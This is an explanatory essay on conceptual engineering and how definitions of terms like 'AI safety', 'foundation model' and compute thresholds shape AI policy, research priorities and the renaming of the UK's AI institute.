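# How AI Safety Terms Are Defined and What the Definitions Do to Policy

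## What conceptual engineering is, and how a definition affects policy

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing and improving concepts, instead of only describing how people use them. The name comes from philosophy, but astronomers, doctors and legislators also do it whenever they deliberately change a word's meaning. AI safety has many recent examples. People coined or borrowed the terms "AI safety", "general-purpose AI", "systemic risk" and "frontier model", usually with a purpose in mind, and legislators have since written several of them into law. Who has which legal duties therefore depends on how the law defines those terms. A company that puts a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market has duties that the maker of a narrower model does not, and a developer of a "frontier model" in California must report certain incidents to the state.

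### From exactness to purpose

Accounts of conceptual engineering usually start with Rudolf Carnap, a logical empiricist who opened his 1950 book on probability by describing a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, one first explains informally what one means by the old concept, using examples and counterexamples. For instance, one might mean "true" as people use it of statements, not as in "a true democracy". Then one proposes the replacement. Because the old concept was inexact, nobody can show that the new one captures it correctly. One can only ask whether it is a good replacement, and Carnap gave four requirements for that.

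Carnap held that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other three requirements permit. He never quite defined exactness, though he liked Arne Naess's idea that one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations. A fruitful concept figures in many general statements, such as empirical laws or mathematical theorems. Similarity conflicts with the other three requirements. It keeps the replacement on topic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, while the others make the replacement worthwhile. Philosophers have argued most about similarity, because Carnap left open in what respect the two concepts have to be alike. W. V. Quine answered that they should be alike in function. On his view, the substitute should do the jobs that make a troublesome expression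 worth keeping, and any other differences don't matter.

Quine's answer raises the question of which jobs are worth doing, and Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on race and gender, made that question central. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, contrasts her approach with two familiar ones. A philosopher who wants to know what knowledge is can examine our ordinary idea of it, or study clear cases to find out what they have in common. In Haslanger's approach, which she calls ameliorative inquiry, the philosopher first asks what the point of having the concept is, and which concept would serve that point best. The purpose can be criticized too, since a concept might perfectly serve a bad one.

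Haslanger's most useful example comes from her son's school district, which counted pupils as "tardy" if they reached homeroom after the 8:25 bell. One Wednesday, when the family was running late, her son told her that nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday, because his teacher didn't hand in that day's attendance sheet until after first period. Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept (here, the district's rule) the manifest concept, and the one people follow in practice (here, the classroom's) the operative concept. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) puts the distinction in a form that is easier to test. The operative concept determines how a group applies a word to particular cases, and the manifest concept is the one the group believes is doing so. One can find the manifest concept by asking people or reading their mission statements, but finding the operative concept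 requires looking at what they include and leave out.

The most general definition of conceptual engineering comes from Herman Cappelen (2020), who describes it in *Conceptual Engineering* as "assessing and developing improvements of our representational devices", which for most purposes means our concepts. He argues that any word could have had a slightly different meaning, and that because meanings develop messily over generations, it would be surprising if a word had ended up with the best one available. Good meanings matter when we think and argue, so we should check the important ones. He adds that people outside philosophy already argue about what words should mean. Suppose a god who knew everything about language announced that "torture", in English, does not include waterboarding. The argument about waterboarding would carry on, and a plausible explanation is that people were arguing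 about what the word ought to cover.

In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, David Chalmers defines conceptual engineering as "designing, implementing, and evaluating concepts", which adds a stage that matters a good deal for law. Designing a concept can be quick, but getting other people to use it and finding out whether it helped are separate tasks.

### The case of "planet"

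In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming celestial bodies, faced a problem at its meeting in Prague. Astronomers had been finding icy objects beyond Neptune, and one of them, now called Eris, has about a third more mass than Pluto, so it had at least as good a claim to being a planet as Pluto did.

A committee of seven had drafted a definition, which the IAU (2006) published on 16 August. A planet would be any body that orbits a star, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and is neither a star nor the satellite of a planet. That gave twelve planets (the familiar nine plus Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon), and more were expected. On 24 August the members passed a different definition, under which a planet orbits the Sun, is nearly round, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its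 orbit" (IAU, 2006). Pluto has not, so there were now eight planets. The members also voted, by 237 to 157 with 17 abstentions, to make Pluto the prototype of a new class of object.

Both texts were improvements by Carnap's requirements. Each was far more exact than listing nine names. The adopted text stayed closer to ordinary usage by keeping the number of planets small, but departed from it by excluding the familiar planet Pluto. The main dispute was about fruitfulness, which depends on what one wants to study. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, reports the planetary scientist Alan Stern's complaint that the Earth would stop being a planet if someone moved it to the outer Solar System, where there is far more orbit to clear. Stern would count any body that is round under its own gravity and too small to be a star. That definition makes sense for geologists,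 who have good reason to group Pluto's mountains and glaciers with those of Mars, but it yields more than a hundred planets, including our Moon. Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, thinks such a wide definition would make the word meaningless, and warns that poor classification "leads you to ask the wrong questions".

The change from "a star" to "the Sun" also excluded planets around other stars, which the draft would have covered. Astronomers still have no official definition for these planets.

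### Does a new definition change the subject?

In 1963, Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that philosophers puzzled by an everyday concept can't solve the puzzle by replacing the concept with an exact scientific one. Doing so, he argued, is only "to change the subject". By the same reasoning, an astronomer who said in 2005 that Pluto is a planet and one who said in 2007 that it isn't might not disagree, because they might be using the word "planet" for two different things.

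Cappelen replies that people can talk about the same thing even when their words differ slightly in meaning. Two speakers who call Jill smart may have different comparison classes in mind, yet we can correctly report that both said Jill is smart. Similarly, "planet" or "family" can change its meaning a little while people continue to discuss the same topic. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) points out that "lunch" once meant a light meal at any hour but now also indicates roughly when the meal takes place. She argues that the role some social concepts play in people's lives can justify treating a new version as an improvement of the old concept rather than a substitute for it.

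These replies seem to show that redefinition is coherent. They do much less to address the practical worry that listeners may go on hearing the old meaning after the speaker has adopted the new one. Cappelen's own work gives a reason to expect this. Words have what he calls lexical effects, which are separate from their definitions. The Coca-Cola company, for example, would lose a great deal of its value if it had to sell the same drink under another name. Many campaigners for same-sex marriage would have refused an invented word that carried identical rights, because they wanted the word "marriage" and everything people associate with it. Anyone who redefines a word that people already value or fear therefore keeps its associations, whether or not the new definition justifies them. This part of Strawson's objection still matters for policy, because an official who hears that a product has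 passed a "safety" test may infer considerably more than the tester meant.

### Does anybody control what words mean?

Cappelen himself has strongly pressed the other standard objection, that a philosopher may design an excellent concept and still have no effect. On his view, a word's meaning depends on how people introduced it long ago, how speakers have passed it along since, and patterns of use too complicated for anyone to survey. In a passage from his 2018 book that Haslanger quotes, he writes that past facts help to fix what words mean, "but we can't change the past".

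He accepts this and carries on. Most thinking about how things should be has little effect on how they are, but people still have reason to work out what would be better. Opinions about crime in Baltimore, for example, seldom reduce it, and he reports having had no more influence over speed bumps in his own street.

The history of "planet" since 2006 supports his view to a fair extent. The IAU controls its own official list, but it has never controlled what the people who study Pluto call it. Only 411 people voted on the redefinition, and within five days more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against it. A 2018 paper that Pearson cites found that planetary scientists were not using the definition. In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he was in the camp of "Make Pluto a Planet Again". This history is hard to reconcile with the Internet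 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of the redefinition as a simple and largely unproblematic explication.

A legislature is in a stronger position because it doesn't need to shift the usage of millions of speakers. It can define a word in an Act, and from the day the Act takes effect, officials and courts have to use that definition when they apply it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* explains that statutory definitions set the scope of a law and of an agency's power to enforce it. They can extend or narrow a word's ordinary meaning, and they can directly give people rights and obligations. A company that dislikes a statutory definition can lobby, sue or restructure its business, but it can't ignore the definition the way an astronomer can ignore the IAU's.

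A legislature still has only partial control over what a term means. Where a statute leaves a term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions fall back on its ordinary meaning, which may differ considerably from what specialists had in mind. A statutory definition also applies only within the statute, and journalists and voters keep whatever meaning they had before. Enacting a definition (the manifest concept) also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it in practice (the operative concept). The school district had the power to define "tardy", but in one of its classrooms no pupil counted as tardy on Wednesdays.

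### The path from a word to a duty

Classifying something as a planet imposes no obligations, which is partly why the dissenters could dismiss the vote. A definition in policy has its effect through a chain of five steps, and the school example is simple enough to show all of them.

1. People use a word to pick out a concern. Teachers notice that some pupils miss the start of lessons, and they call it tardiness.
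2. Someone writes a definition, which turns the concern into a category with an inside and an outside. A pupil who arrives after the start of school is tardy, and everyone else isn't.
3. A proxy makes the category measurable. A proxy is something that officials can measure in place of what the rule is really about, here the 8:25 bell and a mark on an attendance sheet.
4. Duties and penalties attach to the category. A pupil with too many marks can face suspension, or have to repeat the year.
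5. The duties produce records, and the records shape the next decision. An administrator who wants to know whether lateness is getting worse will look at the attendance sheets.

The sheets from that one classroom would make it look as if the school had no lateness on Wednesdays, and an administrator might reasonably conclude that Wednesdays need no attention. The proxy caused the mistake, but the administrator would be treating it as evidence.

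Definitions can also affect policy well before anyone drafts a law. The Institute for Law & AI cites research by Murdick and others showing that how one defines "AI research" affects which measures one uses to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead. It also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by what a system can technically do, while policymakers more often define it by likeness to human performance. They suggest that defining AI by human likeness may turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. A definition can influence either group's priorities even if the group didn't choose those priorities deliberately.

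Most documented failures, however, are failures of proxies. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, so the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The controls did less and less to keep computing power from adversaries, and may have harmed national security by holding back the American technology industry. The rule was over-inclusive, meaning that it covered cases it was not meant for. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s was under-inclusive, meaning that it missed cases it was meant for. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and banned placing them "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space on a path short of a full orbit,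 which the wording did not strictly cover.

The Institute for Law & AI uses "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal term meant to stand in for a law's goal never did so, or gradually stopped doing so. New technology makes the problem worse because legislators have to choose their terms early, when they know least about what the technology will do. By the time they know more, the terms are in statutes and hard to change.

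### The technical terms

New technology also creates a need for new concepts. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three situations. People may lack a concept for something new, have several that fit but no agreement on which to use, or have one that seems to fit but carries values they would reject on reflection. All three occur in AI policy, often for the same product. Understanding the disputes requires a few technical terms.

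An AI model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use them. An AI system is a model together with the software through which people use it, including the interface, any tools such as web search, and the filters that block some requests. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has run on a succession of models. People disagree sharply about whether safety is a property of the model or of the system.

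A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. "Language model" was too narrow, since developers were training models in much the same way on images and other data, and the existing technical names described how the models were trained but not how their use had changed. Developers had begun to build many products on top of one model, so a flaw in the model could turn up in all of them, and the word "foundation" drew attention to that dependence. People now often use the term interchangeably with others such as "generative AI" and "frontier AI". Even so, the Institute for Law & AI considers it a more useful term for regulators than "artificial general intelligence", in part because foundation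 models indisputably exist.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For most large language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The six comes from the way training works. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes four more. (In designs that use only part of the model for each token, one counts only the parameters in use.)

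Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is close to what Meta disclosed for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26, so the same model falls inside one legal category and outside the other. To cross California's threshold with a model of that size, its developer would need nearly 42 trillion tokens.

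Legislators find training compute attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance from two figures in its own plans, and so knows before spending the money whether a rule will apply. But the laws are concerned with harm, and compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for the harm it might cause. The number of operations in a past training run also stays fixed while the circumstances around it change.

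Four questions are worth asking about any term that has entered policy this way. Who defined it, and for what purpose? What rival definitions existed at the time? Which harms and remedies did the chosen definition make easier or harder to notice? How did it affect the budgets, duties and records that came to depend on it?

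## "AI safety": which harms and which research the name covers

Around 2015, researchers who feared that advanced AI might cause human extinction began to call their field "AI safety". David Krueger, a longtime member of that community and later a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, discusses the choice in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He thinks they wanted to make their concern look legitimate by widening the field to include more ordinary problems, such as preventing self-driving car crashes. This partly worked, but some people adopted the name without the original concern. Krueger's fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Members of the original community had popularized that narrower term to stop the dilution of "AI safety". An early research agenda that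 used it, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), openly neglects "many non-existential safety and social issues".

The name has therefore had both a wide and a narrow meaning for most of the time it has been in use. The difference matters in practice because universities, funders and governments use the name when deciding whose work to read, fund or ask about. A minister who convenes "AI safety experts" may or may not invite someone who studies racial bias in hiring software, depending on how officials interpret the phrase.

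### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest attempt to use conceptual engineering to settle what "AI safety" covers. They compare three conceptions of AI safety, each with its own test for whether a research project belongs to the field.

| Conception | A research project belongs to AI safety if... | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems | work on whether a government's use of AI is legitimate |
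| Catastrophic Conception | it deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future AI systems | work on bias in today's hiring software |
| Engineering Conception | it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI | philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power |

Many researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, and several standard descriptions of the field resemble it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the early technical agenda, is about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real systems. Wikipedia's entry mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks" in an influential 2021 paper, and the introductory essays on the AI Alignment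 Forum, a website for researchers, start from machines much more intelligent than people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safety Conception may be close to the manifest concept but isn't the operative one.

Their evidence about the operative concept is weaker than it looks because they mostly quote definitions and mission statements. These are better evidence of what people believe they mean by the term than of how they classify particular cases. Records of papers that AI safety workshops rejected, or of applications that funders rejected as off topic, would test the claim more directly.

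The Engineering Conception appeals to people who want to bring separate research communities together. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed a way of evaluating AI, inspired by safety engineering, that would cover both the risks that concern "ethics" researchers and those that concern "safety" researchers. Safety engineers identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. The Engineering Conception differs from the Safety Conception only if it restricts which methods count as AI safety. If it meant only that AI safety and engineering both try to prevent harm, the two conceptions would be the same.

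The Safety Conception is wide, but it excludes some ethical research. Research on how to explain a computer's decision to the person it affects would not be AI safety if it were done because people deserve explanations, whether or not explaining prevents any harm. Nor would research on how AI could make new forms of political representation possible.

### The argument for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a concept of AI safety should serve two purposes. It should explain what makes the field's typical research programmes a single field (their purpose A), and it should help to reduce the harms that AI systems cause (purpose B). They think a concept can reduce harm indirectly, because the way people divide up research affects which projects get priority and which experts advise on policy.

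For purpose A, they observe that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers test whether a model withstands hostile inputs, or try to work out how it arrives at its answers, and this work is not specific to catastrophes. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss this common explanation. The Engineering Conception fails because some central questions, such as whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to gather power, are not engineering questions. A conception wider than the Safety Conception would include projects with no common aim.

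They also raise an objection about gatekeeping. Suppose two papers report similar experiments on a current model, but only one argues that the results will carry over to more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper counts as AI safety, and most people who make such arguments already accept the Catastrophic Conception. The criticism is fair, but a milder version applies to the Safety Conception, which also classifies research by its aim. Two papers on classifying blurred images could report identical experiments, and only the one that mentioned preventing accidents would count as AI safety.

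For purpose B, they imagine three research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and policymakers consult experts according to how much they know about reducing it.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, the same rules apply, but only to catastrophic harms from future systems.
- In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but only projects that use engineering methods and only experts who are engineers.

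The Safe Scenario does best because the other two communities rule out some useful projects and experts before comparing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think a narrow focus would harm work on catastrophic risk itself, since researchers with broader training in how technology and society interact may have insights about the whole range of risks.

### Whether a wide name leads to good priorities

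The core of the argument about purpose B is a piece of arithmetic. Let v(x) be the harm that a project x would prevent, let S be the set of all projects that aim to reduce harm from AI, and let T be the smaller set that a narrower conception allows. Then

max v(x) over S ≥ max v(x) over T

because every project in T is also in S. Anyone who picks the best item from a long list does at least as well as someone who picks the best item from part of it.

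This holds whatever the projects are, but it depends on the community picking the best one, which the Safe Scenario stipulates. A wide name doesn't ensure that a field will "prioritize by merit," nor is a wide name necessary for that. A field with a wide name might fund whatever was fashionable, or whatever its most senior members already worked on. A foundation could treat a narrow field as one of several, compare it on its merits with research on bias and privacy, and divide its money sensibly.

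The wording of purpose B also favours their answer. They ask for a concept that helps to reduce the harms caused by AI systems, and the Safety Conception defines the field as research that aims to reduce those harms. This gives the Safety Conception an advantage from the start, though it doesn't make the argument circular, since a group can define itself by an aim and then pursue it badly. A narrow conception would look considerably better if the purpose were instead to make sure somebody works on harms that no court, market or election will deal with in time. People whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan can complain, sue and vote, but nobody will be able to do any of those things after an extinction.

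Dilution is also a practical worry, because grant committees will often prefer measurable results to estimates that nobody can check. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a disaster that would kill 100 million people, and another will certainly save 1,000 lives. The first saves 100,000 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as the second. But if its chance of success is really one in a million, it saves only 100 in expectation, a tenth as many as the second. Nobody can check which probability is right, so a committee may choose the second project and sincerely describe this as choosing on merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this point against the Catastrophic Conception, but it is also a reason to expect a broad field to drift towards present harms even if catastrophic ones matter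 more.

They anticipate the worry that research on catastrophic risks would lose priority in the Safe Scenario, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces more harm than other work, the community will still put it first. If it doesn't, as they suspect, then the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous one. This is correct about the community they imagine, but it doesn't address how much worse real committees are at estimating the value of work on events that have never happened. A broad field that set aside part of its budget for extreme risks would keep most of the benefits, although it would no longer rank everything on a single scale.

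### The case for a narrow name

The best argument for a narrow name is more about politics than research. Paul Christiano, a researcher who puts the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at around 10–20%, made it in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022). He used "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots inoffensive, and Christiano worried that people who found those chatbots irritating would turn against alignment in general. An argument about corporate content policies could then hurt efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. One commenter on the post already thought alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics".

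Krueger believes that something similar has happened to "AI safety". He says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated it with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. The association was easy to make because racial and gender bias had been a major focus of early work on the safety of language models. He isn't sure how well the tactic worked, and he doesn't think confusion about the term has done much damage to the debate overall. A narrow name would not necessarily have protected the field either, because critics who regard extinction as science fiction would have found the field easier to attack.

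Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, accepts the worry about a backlash but argues, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, against treating work on existential safety as disjoint from work on nearer problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also oppose this separation, and say that their arguments apply to any separate discipline that deals only with existential risks, whatever its name. These arguments count against "existential safety" as a field of its own, but much less against the term as a name for a specialism, like oncology within medicine. A specialism can have its own name, and even its own funding, while its members still read the same journals as everyone else.

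### How the meaning of "safe" has spread

Officials and engineers more often need to know whether a particular system is safe than which research belongs to a field, and a wide meaning of "safe" has different effects when they judge a system. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how that meaning has widened. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how concepts to do with harm gradually come to cover more. "Bullying", for example, once referred to intentional and repeated aggression by a more powerful child. It crept vertically when people applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, and horizontally when they applied it to new kinds of case, such as adults at work or messages online.

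Fearnley and Habli need a starting definition to show that the concept has crept, and they take it from safety science, where a dominant definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. What counts as acceptable varies between industries and involves value judgements, and a system that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. They chose this baseline partly because AI researchers have borrowed many of the discipline's methods, and partly because international standards use it, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and its counterpart for cars.

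Measured against that baseline, "safe AI" has crept horizontally in two directions, towards existential risk and towards systemic injustice, meaning harm that social structures do to whole groups. The British government's institute counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that making AI safe also meant protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Vertical creep has mostly affected the idea of harm to health. Safety engineers traditionally looked for death, injury and severe psychological damage, whereas some proposed safety tests for chatbots now include effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

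Which harms count as later additions to the term depends on the baseline. In the community that Krueger describes, extinction was the original concern and car crashes were added later. It is also odd to treat extinction as a new kind of harm, since it would be the worst possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but lose all control over their lives. Those scenarios do seem to involve a new kind of harm, but what is new about extinction itself is that engineers have no record of past accidents from which to estimate its likelihood.

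They list good and bad effects of the creep but decline to say whether it has been good or bad overall. Risk managers who look for more kinds of harm will find more, and may notice how one harm contributes to another. They also expect better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Because "safe" can now mean so many things, developers have to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them. This is a benefit, but it mostly repairs a problem the creep caused, since there was less need to explain when everyone understood safety to mean the absence of injury and damage.

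People in the field quarrel over what AI safety should include. After the international AI Safety Summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had lost their jobs. Lumping values together also hides conflicts between them. If accuracy, fairness and emotional comfort all count as "safety", a company that improves one while making another worse can truthfully report that it has made its product safer.

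These problems mainly affect people who have to give a yes-or-no answer. A research field can use a broad definition, because accepting a paper on bias at a conference doesn't stop anyone from studying extinction risks. But an inspector who has to certify a system as safe needs a short list of harms and a standard for each. One can therefore accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion about the field and still want a much narrower definition in a licence or a contract.

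### What published research already covers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) take a third position, based on a count of papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they argue that people have come to identify AI safety with existential risk. They warn that this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

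To show that AI safety covers more than existential risk, researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from influential papers. They found nearly 2,800 candidates, kept 383 after reading them, and sorted these into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by messy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with theoretical work on machines that modify themselves or resist correction.

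The result depends partly on the search, which covered papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians also use "robust" for methods that cope with messy data, so the search could pick up papers unrelated to safety. Requiring each paper to give safe AI as part of its motivation removed some of these. The search also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, as the paper acknowledges. The count is therefore good evidence that many engineers do safety research without any interest in extinction, but weaker evidence about the community that most often calls itself "AI safety".

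Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's remedy is a pluralistic conception that allows many motives, including existential ones. In practice this is close to the Safety Conception, but they justify it differently. They present AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks, which brings them nearer to the Engineering Conception. An essay on whether machines would seek power fits that history less well, although their review includes philosophical papers.

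### Whether warnings about extinction distract the public

Much of the argument over the name is about which risks deserve attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, since reckless or malicious people could use AI to do harm long before any machine did so on its own. An editorial in *Nature* that June told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting extreme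 positions about superintelligence dominate the debate, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in this claim. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from current problems. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the investment led people to neglect present harms.

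*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the claim on the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, or 10,800 in all. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants in February then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in May rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in June gave all three ratings.

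Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the February experiment it made people think AI slightly more capable of causing them. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

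One result went the other way in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely for the June sample. But the designs differed in that half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them.

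The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that hearing about extinction immediately makes a person care less about bias. They don't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also give every risk a high score, because the ratings didn't require them to divide limited resources among the risks.

### Whether they distract institutions

Budgets are different, because a government can't spend the same research money on two problems. Several critics were concerned about institutions from the start. In Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar warned that the focus on superintelligence could distract regulators and AI researchers as well as the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes individuals from institutions. It interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence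 against distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Public opinion can affect all of these, but only indirectly. Officials may follow the advice of a small group whose views differ from the public's, and voter surveys wouldn't show this. Lazar and Nelson pointed out in 2023 that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. This pattern is consistent with extreme risks distracting from present harms, but also with companies cutting costs and governments reacting to ChatGPT. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking grants, team sizes and invitations to official consultations over several years, and checking whether money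 for extreme risks came out of work on present harms or out of something unrelated to AI.

The closest available evidence is on collaboration. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. However, they assigned authors to fields by keywords, and about half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both, so the fields overlap more than the 83.1% figure suggests.

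In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later examined whether the two literatures discuss each other. They used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers and checked a sample by hand. They found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 attacked it outright, and 59 tried to combine the two fields. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against hostile inputs, one of the areas that Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both sides share.

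Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose joint conferences and want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis could dilute lines of research that do better on their own. They suggest that funding, which they did not study, may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields. Few papers in either field assess the other's concerns, so government officials who want advice on both present and catastrophic harms will usually have to invite people from both fields and make the comparison themselves.

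## From "safety" to "security": the renaming of government AI institutes

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit. Both test advanced models and study their risks, but neither can order a company to do anything. Both had dropped "safety" from their names by the summer of 2025.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and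 the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the sentence about bias, since the institute had earlier treated biased outputs as relevant to safety. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) partly explained this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The institute would no longer work on bias, but his department would continue to address it through other programmes. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", which the new name might seem to exclude, as well as from malicious people. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

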